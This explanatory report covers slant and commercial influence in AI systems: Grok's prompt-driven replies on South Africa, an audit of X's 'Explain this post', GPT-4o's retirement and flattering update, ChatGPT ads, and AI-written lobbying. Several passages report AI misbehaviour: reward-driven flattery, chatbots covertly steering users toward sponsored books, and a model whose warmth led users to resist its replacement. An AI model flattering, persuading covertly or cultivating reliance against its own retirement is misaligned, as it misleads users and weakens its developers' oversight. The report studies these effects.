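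When review misses a slant in AI text, publication can make that slant more influential. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 37 per cent of people said they trust most news most of the time, but only 20 per cent trust news from chatbots. Readers give AI text in a newspaper the higher level of trust if they don't know that AI wrote it, and they rarely know. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it.

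A publisher's name can add authority to a story the publisher never ran. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, but it came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI warned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

The EU's AI Act relies on editors too, since it exempts AI-generated text that has been reviewed from its labelling rule. This makes sense for errors that an editor can find. But when a slant can't be seen in any single article, the text can pass review and reach readers with the slant intact and no label to warn them.

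## Designers' choices, and the system's effect on its designers

A slant that an editor misses in AI-written text often comes from the model developer's earlier choices, such as which texts to train on or which answers to reward. A few people at one company can change the answers that millions of people receive by changing those choices. Models also influence their designers, because designers rely on models in their own work and respond to users who like a model.

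### Where a slant can enter

In the Taipei Times, Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics describes five layers of a chatbot where its developer or someone else can shape what it tells people.

| Layer | What the designers choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which texts the model learns from | Musk launched Grokipedia to supply training data for Grok |
| Post-training | Which answers human or AI raters reward | After President Trump returned to office, Apple changed its instructions so that its AI would not label his MAGA supporters "radical" or "extreme" |
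| Web search | Which pages the chatbot reads before it answers | A developer can block known propaganda sites |
| System prompt | What standing instructions the model receives | Grok's prompt told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims |
| Filters | Which questions and answers to block or alter | Filters on Chinese chatbots remove references to the Tiananmen Square massacre |

A company can change the system prompt within minutes, while new training data takes effect only after the next round of training. Users see only the final answer, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a slant comes from the system prompt or from training. The slant may also be unintentional. Nobody has shown, for example, that any developer wanted its model to make edited posts more favourable to gun control.

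### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a case in which a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?", Grok replied about the same subject.

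xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. According to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025), the company said that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of its policies. The employee had got around the company's existing review process. xAI did not name the employee or publish the altered instruction.

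Other evidence fits the claim that someone changed the prompt. Golbeck pointed out that Grok kept making nearly identical points, although chatbots' answers usually vary. SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked Grok about its repeated focus on the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. That reply is weak evidence by itself, since a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be made up.

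Without xAI's internal records, outsiders can't tell whether the change was really unauthorised. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, and The Decoder notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February. Even if the company's account is accurate, one employee was able to change Grok's answers to people across a social network.

The instruction was also easy to notice. Golbeck thought whoever wrote it had made a mistake that made the answer appear far more often than intended. An instruction that applied only to conversations about Africa or farming might have stayed in place much longer.

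xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and publish Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub.

### Tracing a slant to one instruction

Published prompts let outsiders test how a particular instruction changes the answers. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with "Explain this post", the button on X that asks Grok for background on a post. They chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, each from a different account, and sent each post to Grok five times with X's published instructions. Grok returned three one-sentence claims each time, for a total of 1,170, and another model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

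Grok supported the pro-life posts more often than the pro-choice posts. Most of its claims in response to pro-life posts supported the writer's position and 4 per cent opposed it, compared with 35 per cent and 10 per cent for pro-choice posts. The estimated gap in support is 24 percentage points (95 per cent interval 9 to 38).

X's instructions included four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers repeated the test four times, leaving out a different guideline each time:

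- A guideline to include only context and backstory made Grok's claims more neutral.
- A guideline to use relevant scientific studies made them less neutral.
- A guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" produced more pro-life claims and fewer of both other kinds. ("Based" is internet slang for being boldly unconcerned with what others think.)

The guideline about mainstream narratives increased the gap in support by 20 points (interval 11 to 28). Without the guideline, the researchers could no longer detect a slant in either direction.

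This guideline doesn't mention abortion. Grok may treat the pro-choice position as mainstream and therefore challenge it, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. It also didn't show that anyone at X wanted a pro-life slant. Someone reading the prompt could have suspected that the guideline would favour views outside the mainstream, but would have needed an experiment to find out which side it favoured on abortion, and by how much.

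The audit covered one topic, with posts from 2016, and measured Grok's claims rather than their effect on readers. It used xAI's programming interface instead of the button, so the live feature could behave differently.

### Governments as censors and customers

Designers also face pressure from governments. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and the filters that Faddoul describes are one way to avoid forbidden subjects. These rules apply to services in China, but the experiments with scripted newspaper articles suggested that Chinese state media can also affect foreign models through their training data.

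The US government has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025, President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply them. The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

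Agencies must obtain basic documents about each model and give users a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, the vendor's own bias tests and any changes made to satisfy another government. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. In October 2026 the Pentagon reminded its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them sample contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

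Technology companies object that the rules are too vague to follow. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), an industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI argued that language models produce probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate. It wanted contracts to require only "commercially reasonable efforts". Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still objecting in August, after a contract clause was revised.

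The rules apply only to models that the government buys. But a developer might find it cheaper to adjust one model for all customers than to maintain a separate version for the government, and the rules would then affect the public too. The government also has its own political interests. The order's neutrality principle gives only one example of "ideological dogma", DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), which Trump's opponents generally support.

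The US government's own chatbot shows how the two principles can conflict. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that America.gov launched on 29 September. Asked about fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, it answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result. A day later it declined to answer the same question because it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections".

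Refusing withholds a factual answer that the truth-seeking principle seems to require, even though it may look neutral. Nobody outside the government knows why the chatbot changed. It still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst in American history, so any instruction to protect him was at least incomplete.

### Developers' tests of their own models

Developers can check for political slant with pairs of opposite requests. They might ask a model for one essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another against it, then compare the essays' length and quality and how willing the model was to write each. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs of prompts and one of its own models as the main grader.

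A model can do well on such a test and still lean to one side when someone asks for its view. In a Washington Post analysis, summarised by 商傳媒, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of the roughly 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent, but never only a right-leaning view.

Neither kind of test establishes what a neutral answer would be. Presenting both sides may be fair on a question of values, but it would mislead on who won the 2020 election. Both tests could also miss a slant in how models edit text, since models' stated opinions poorly predicted how they changed people's posts. A developer that chooses the questions, the standard and the grader therefore has a lot of control over its own score, even if it acts in good faith.

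### How users defended GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online under the hashtag #keep4o. Two days after the removal, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*.

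The protesters had several reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the campaign. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also objected to having the choice made for them. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how most users felt.

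The campaign also affected later models. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o had thus influenced its designers indirectly, because its outputs had made some users fond of it and those users had put pressure on OpenAI. Nobody had planned this, and it did not require the model to want to survive.

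The campaign was partly ordinary customer feedback. Companies often bring back popular products, and someone who has built a business around a model has good reason to complain when it disappears. But a chatbot can also help create the user preferences that its makers then use to judge it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its removal. OpenAI itself treated emotional reliance on GPT-4o as a safety problem and presented reducing it as an improvement in GPT-5.

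The users' power had limits. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 despite renewed protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. If that figure includes users without a subscription, the share was higher among those who could choose GPT-4o.

Some supporters have continued the campaign. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal from October that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Anyone with enough computing power could then run GPT-4o, and OpenAI could no longer withdraw it.

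Users also influence designers by rating individual answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Users who rated flattering answers highly had therefore helped make the model more flattering to everyone.

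### When designers rely on models

Designers increasingly use models to build and evaluate other models. Faddoul notes that AI "teachers", which score answers against a written set of principles, are replacing some of the people who rate answers in post-training. If a teacher consistently scores one side's arguments higher, the new model learns to favour that side, and the designers may never see the individual scores that caused it.

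Researchers who study these systems also depend on them. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to classify 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Velez and colleagues used AI tools to design, carry out, analyse and write up their experiment on stealth persuasion. Neither study shows that a model distorted the results, but a model's error could affect what designers and regulators conclude about these systems.

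A judge's slant affects some comparisons more than others. In the audit of X, GPT-5.4 classified the claims that Grok made both with and without the guideline about mainstream narratives. If GPT-5.4 too often classified claims as pro-life, it would have done so in both conditions, and most of the error would cancel out in the difference between them. The error would not cancel out in the 24-point gap in the original answers. Researchers can check a judge by having people label a sample of the same answers, though this takes time and people can be biased too.

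### Who can restrict the designers?

A company that restricts what its chatbot may say can also remove the restriction. Internal rules, such as requiring two people to approve every change to a prompt, can bind individual employees but not the owner, who can change the rules or replace the people who apply them. A limit on the designers themselves therefore has to come from outside the company.

Some of that pressure comes from the market, and in these cases it worked faster than regulators usually do. Users noticed Grok's claims almost immediately, the replies had stopped by the next day, and xAI began publishing its prompts without a court order. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update after complaints and restored GPT-4o within two days. Velez and colleagues also expect consumers to object to overt persuasion, which worked best in their experiment.

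But users can punish a company for a slant only if they notice and dislike it. Nobody could have found the pattern in "Explain this post" by pressing the button once or twice. Some slants also attract customers. People liked GPT-4o's warmth, and Musk advertised Grok as an alternative to rivals he considered "woke". Competition may therefore produce chatbots with different slants rather than neutral ones. That could be acceptable if people knew what they were choosing, as many newspaper readers do, but they would need reliable information about each system.

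Disclosure can help outsiders trace a system's slant to its designers' choices. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace the slant on abortion to one guideline because X's instructions were public. The American procurement rules let agencies ask for similar information, but don't require vendors to publish it. A published prompt also leaves out the training data and the filters, and the company could use a different prompt from the one it publishes. Independent auditors would need to compare the live system with the published version, and repeat the tests whenever the company changed the system.

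Companies have little reason to welcome such audits, so auditors may get access only if the law requires it. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms in the EU must undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Act's transparency requirements. Tsirtsis and colleagues still doubt that enforcement will be effective, partly because large technology companies oppose the EU's rules.

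A law that prescribes the right political answers would be more dangerous than one that requires disclosure, because it would transfer control over the answers from the company to the government. Under a disclosure rule, outside researchers and the public judge the answers.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure and bans some uses of AI altogether. Article 5 prohibits placing on the market, or using, an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if three further conditions hold:

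1. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. They lead people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Another part of the article prohibits systems that distort people's behaviour harmfully by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the provisions on fines took effect that August. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

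A chatbot that used false medical claims to persuade a patient to stop taking essential medicine could meet all the ban's conditions. Grok's claims about South Africa were misleading, but they are a harder case because a regulator would have to identify a decision they caused and show that it was likely to do significant harm. The slant in "Explain this post" is even less likely to fall under the ban, since every claim could be accurate and a reader might change an opinion without making a particular decision. A designer who gives a chatbot a mild political slant can therefore influence many people without breaking the ban.

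## Advertising in and by AI systems

Companies and political campaigns pay to change what people buy and how they vote, and AI gives them new ways to do it. They can buy a labelled ad that appears beside a chatbot's answer, or pay for a recommendation of their product within the answer itself. They can also use AI to make ads for television, websites and social media. Each of these needs a different safeguard. Keeping advertisers out of a chatbot's answers, for example, does not affect a campaign video that runs on another platform.

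### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, according to its launch announcement, to adults in the United States on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. In October it published a technical account, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the process:

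1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. An index finds ads with similar embeddings, without comparing the conversation with every ad in the system.
3. A language model trained for this task interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
4. Other checks assess whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, enforce OpenAI's policies and remove duplicates.
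5. An auction, not the model, decides which ad appears and what it costs.
6. A final check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

The ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model. Osmundson (2026) notes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system can follow what a user wants across several messages. If someone asks about back pain, then desks, then prices, the questions together reveal more about what they want than any one would alone.

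OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest product wins. The winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose two companies want to advertise below a conversation about quick dinners:

| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
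|---|---|---|---|
| Meal kits | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Cookware | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The meal-kit company wins despite its lower bid and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50 a click. This favours ads that suit the conversation, which is better for users than selling the space to whoever pays most. It also makes a more accurate reading of the user's needs worth money.

OpenAI's ad system is designed to steer readers, since it chooses ads partly by their expected effect on them. Some campaigns are optimised for "conversions" such as purchases, and advertisers can send OpenAI data on which users went on to buy. An honest, clearly labelled ad is still persuasion rather than manipulation, because readers can see that someone paid for it and can ignore it.

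### What the separation protects

In ChatGPT, the services, models and code that select ads are separate from those that write answers. If the system works as OpenAI describes it, the model that writes the reply never receives an advertiser's bid, so a meal-kit company can't pay to have ChatGPT call its kits the best. This limit is firmer than a system prompt that tells a model to ignore advertisers, because the model can't favour a bidder if it has no information about who is bidding.

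The separation doesn't stop the ads from using what people tell ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) presents ChatGPT to advertisers as a place where decisions take shape. ChatGPT's ads draw on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, on the person's wider use of ChatGPT. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes the company's promise that advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as the number of views or clicks. That protects users' privacy from advertisers but doesn't make the targeting less precise. A parent who asks why a baby won't sleep may see an ad for a sleep product just after reading the answer, when the ad is most likely to work.

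OpenAI also has a commercial interest in what people discuss. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that 20 per cent of weekly users show "commercial intent", which is 200 million people on a base of one billion. Conversations about purchases are worth more to the company than other conversations, so it could raise its income by training ChatGPT to offer product comparisons more often, even if no advertiser paid for a particular answer. Keeping the ad software separate from the model wouldn't prevent this, because the training would change the model that writes the answers.

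Outsiders could look for such a change, though it would be difficult. They could put the same questions to ChatGPT before and after a large group of advertisers joined, and count how often it suggested buying something or named the advertisers' brands. A new version of the model might also explain a difference, however. Comparing free users with Plus subscribers, who see no ads, would be a weaker test because the two plans may use different models.

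Independent research has begun by studying the ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) uses a large-scale analysis to examine who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. OpenAI is developing trials in which DoubleVerify and IAS would evaluate "brand suitability", meaning whether ads appear next to conversations that suit the advertiser. These evaluations would protect the advertiser's reputation, but wouldn't test whether ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers.

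### How much the ads change what people buy

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its ads reached 89 countries and that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The Information reported 83 countries, and only 20,000 advertisers in late August (*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). By the end of August, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, ten times the figure The Next Web (2026) reported in April.

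Even so, a billion dollars a year is only about a dollar for each weekly user. OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. If all the revenue came from clicks at $4 each, advertisers would buy 250 million clicks a year, or about 5 million a week, and fewer than one user in 200 would click an ad in a given week. The real share could be higher, since advertisers usually pay less than their maximum bid. Other advertisers pay for displays, and an ad can influence people who never click on it.

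*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) summarises early results that OpenAI has published from the companies that measure its ads. For WeightWatchers, the cost of each new customer credited to ChatGPT ads was 15.3 per cent lower than its benchmark for search ads. For Portland Leather, 93 per cent of visitors from the ads were new. Neither figure shows influence, because an ad can get credit for someone who would have found the company anyway.

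A result for the wellness brand Dose is more informative. The measurement firm WorkMagic reported a statistically significant rise in sales, with new customers making 67 per cent of the additional purchases, meaning those that wouldn't have happened without the ads. That percentage doesn't tell us how many additional purchases there were. OpenAI also chose which results to publish, and a company that sells ads has little reason to publish unfavourable ones. OpenAI says it is exploring experiments that compare different regions, which would give better evidence if it published all the results.

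In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed the ads. This is mildly reassuring, although users may leave an ad on the screen because they haven't noticed it.

### Rules on politics and other sensitive subjects

TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reports that OpenAI initially barred ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. The company also excluded advertisers in politics, health, dating and financial services. Users it knew or predicted to be under 18 would see no ads.

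These limits can change. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. In October the company was still promising to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable and sensitive conversations. There are ordinary reasons to relax a broad ban, such as letting a pharmacy advertise plasters, but OpenAI could relax its ban on political ads in the same way.

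The ban on political topics also depends on software recognising them. A question about replacing a gas boiler, for example, may concern both a purchase and a disputed climate policy. If the system classifies the question as political, it blocks useful ads for heat pumps, but if it classifies the question as commercial, an energy company can reach people as they form a view on the policy.

Battelle sees the launch as a repeat of what Google and Facebook did when they started with harmless-looking ads and built much more sophisticated businesses around them. He points out that OpenAI reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models". OpenAI has since added some, including ads with pictures that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). The company says it labels these ads and keeps them separate from the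 user's image.

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a larger change, a test of "Sponsored Agents". A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent that the business sponsors. ChatGPT's own answers remain separate, but the agent works for the seller. In experiments on political issues, conversations with AI have been considerably more persuasive than fixed messages, so a sponsored agent could have more influence than a banner ad. The Next Web warned in April that conversational ads could make it harder to tell paid content from unpaid content, because they look like what people came to ChatGPT for.

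### Paid recommendations inside an answer

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its replies. They assigned 179 people to a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants had trouble noticing the ads and rated the replies with unlabelled ads more highly. But when the researchers revealed the ads, participants found them manipulative and intrusive. A company that judged this design only by users' ratings could therefore conclude that people liked it.

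Ratings don't show whether the ads change what people choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), reports two experiments in which 2,012 people picked an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using the search engine, which gave sponsored books better placement, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those using a chatbot that tried to persuade them.

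Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, people who ignored the promotion should have picked one about 20 per cent of the time. The search placement therefore added about 2 percentage points, while the chatbot added about 41. Most participants didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them. When the researchers told it to hide that it was promoting books, fewer than one in ten detected the promotion.

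Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect. This may be because people can learn from a label that someone paid for a recommendation, but not what the chatbot would have recommended otherwise. Someone who knows little about the books has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

These participants were choosing an e-book, so little was at stake. They might have been more careful with a car or a pension. The experiments also provide no evidence about ChatGPT's current ads, which appear below the answers. But the results are a reason to keep ads there, and to worry about Sponsored Agents, where the conversation is labeled but designed to serve the seller.

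### Ad-free pledges and the cost of free access

Some companies may be able to avoid the problem by not selling ads. In February 2026, in *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads and its answers free of advertisers' influence. It argued that when a user mentions trouble sleeping, a chatbot without ads can explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads also has to consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic was concerned about the company's incentives, which separate software does not remove.

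OpenAI defends ads as a way to fund access, saying they help support a free version for more than a billion people a week, many of whom might not pay for a subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) makes the same case for Go, a paid plan that also shows ads. At launch, people on the free plan could avoid ads by accepting fewer messages and giving up tools such as image generation.

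The argument that ads can fund free access to chatbots is a serious one, because a chatbot that only paying customers can use leaves out people who might benefit from it most. However, it supports labelled ads beside the answers, not paid recommendations within them. Its strength also depends on how much of the cost the ads cover, and a dollar per user per year is unlikely to cover much.

An ad-free company still has commercial reasons to influence its users, because it wants them to keep subscribing. OpenAI released an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o ten months before ChatGPT had ads. A pledge to stay ad-free is also easy to withdraw. Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered its pledge, which is better than a quiet change but doesn't bind the company to stay ad-free.

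### Political ads made with AI

Campaigns can use AI without access to a chatbot's answers, by generating a video and paying a television station or social platform to show it. Companies can do the same with product ads, and OpenAI now lets businesses create ads to run in ChatGPT by writing a few prompts. Using AI reduces the cost of making an ad but not the cost of getting people to see it.

By one count, campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, as Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000. The increase looks so large mainly because spending started near zero. In 2025, the tracking firm AdImpact forecast that spending on political advertising for the midterms would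 reach $10.8 billion. If that forecast was about right, AI-generated ads made up less than 2 per cent of the total.

The count measures what campaigns paid to show the ads, not how many votes the ads changed, and many campaigns would probably have bought similar ads without AI. To find the effect of using AI, researchers would have to show some voters an AI-made ad and others a conventional ad with the same message. The effect could be negative if viewers found the AI version shoddy or dishonest. To find out whether the ad changed votes at all, researchers would need a separate experiment comparing people who saw the ad with people who saw none.

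The total also covers very different uses. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), some ads used AI images in place of stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that the candidate never gave. An invented speech is far more misleading than a generated picture of a wheat field, because it can give voters a false reason to reject a candidate. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it.

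### The EU's rules on political advertising

The EU regulates who pays for a political ad and how it reaches people, whether or not AI made it. Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, requires every political ad to carry a label and a notice that identifies the sponsor, the amount paid and the vote or law it concerns. Online, advertisers may target people using their personal data only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political ads about it.

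These rules would seriously restrict a chatbot that sold political ads. A conversation can reveal a user's political opinions, so using it to choose an ad could be profiling that the regulation forbids. If a party paid for a favourable answer, that answer would also need a label and a notice, because the regulation covers political messages in any medium. The notice would identify who had paid, but the book experiments suggest that it might not make the answer much less persuasive.

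Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply with its regulation on political advertising, citing legal uncertainty and practical difficulties. A campaign therefore can't pay to show an AI-made video on YouTube or Facebook there, but its supporters can still post the video for free. The regulation exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity. It also doesn't apply to a chatbot that favours one party because of its training, if nobody paid for the bias and no political actor was behind it.

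## Lobbying with AI-written letters, comments and petitions

Unlike a political ad, a lobbying campaign can succeed without changing voters' minds, if it convinces officials that voters already agree with it. Lobbyists have long organised letters and petitions for this purpose, and some have faked them, a practice called astroturfing because it imitates a grassroots movement. AI can produce thousands of letters that all look different for little money.

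### Why officials pay attention to letters

Legislators can't commission a poll on every bill, so they use their mail to judge what people want. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain that a letter is informative partly because it takes effort to write. Someone who spends an evening writing about a tax probably cares about it. If a model can write the letter in seconds, legislators can no longer infer from it that anyone made that effort.

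The best-known case of mass fake comments came before ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, asked for views on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. It received about 22 million comments. The Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, summarises the New York Attorney General's finding that nearly 18 million were fake. Contractors for the broadband industry, which supported repeal, submitted more than 8.5 million, and a 19-year-old student who opposed it used software to invent names and addresses for another 7.7 million.

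The industry's campaign cost $4.2 million, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That is about 50 cents a comment. Internal documents described by Fortune (2021) show that the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Comments can therefore help even an official who has already decided, because they let him present the decision as popular.

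These campaigns were easy to detect because they reused the same text. Only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38 per cent of the total. A language model can word every comment differently, which removes this clue.

### What Schneier and Sanders expected

In January 2023, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warned that AI could plan lobbying campaigns as well as write the messages. Their essay in Schneier on Security, *AI and Political Lobbying*, describes a system that would study political networks and choose whom to approach. It might target undecided members of the committee handling a tax bill, then members of the majority party as the bill neared a vote. It could react to events faster than human lobbyists and work in every US state at once, whereas lobbying firms tend to specialise in one.

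Researchers had already tested a simple version. Their program gave a language model summaries of bills in Congress and a company's description of itself, and prompted it to classify each bill as relevant to the company or not. For each bill it classified as relevant, the model drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor requesting changes.

The forecast was right about drafting, since companies now sell AI tools for writing to officials, and some of these tools also help with strategy. The British service Objector scans planning applications near a user's home, ranks possible grounds for objection as high, medium or low impact, and writes letters and speeches. But its users already know which authority to address. Neither Objector nor the American campaigns described below show an AI choosing which officials to lobby, or when.

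### The experiment with state legislators

Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators would answer AI-written letters. In 2020 they sent about 7,200 US state legislators 32,398 emails on gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. Cornell undergraduates had written a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each issue. The researchers used these 12 letters to train GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and generated 100 letters for each side of each issue. Each legislator received a random mixture of human and AI letters.

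Blackwood (2023) reports in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* that legislators replied to 17.3 per cent of the human letters and 15.4 per cent of the AI letters. The gap is statistically significant but small. At those rates, a campaign would need to send about 12 per cent more AI letters than human ones to get the same number of replies. Reply rates did not detectably differ on gun control, health and education, but on the other three issues the rate for AI letters was about 4 percentage points lower.

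Some legislators noticed problems. One letter began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Other letters lacked any detail about the district, and a few legislators said their districts were so small that they could spot a fake because they didn't recognise the name. Current models rarely make mistakes as crude as calling Rebecca a father, and a campaign can add local details itself. A member of Congress with hundreds of thousands of constituents can't rely on recognising names.

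A reply is a rough measure of influence, since an office may answer politely and then ignore the letter. Each legislator also received only about five emails, so the experiment can't show what happens when thousands arrive before a vote. Students wrote the human letters, so both kinds of constituent mail were made up, and letters from real constituents might have received more replies than either.

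### Who wrote to the California air regulators?

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules encouraging a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

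A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, but he did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

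The evidence does not establish that AI wrote the campaign's emails. In Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, though he confirms that the company offers it to clients. Planning Magazine reports that the air district did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails.

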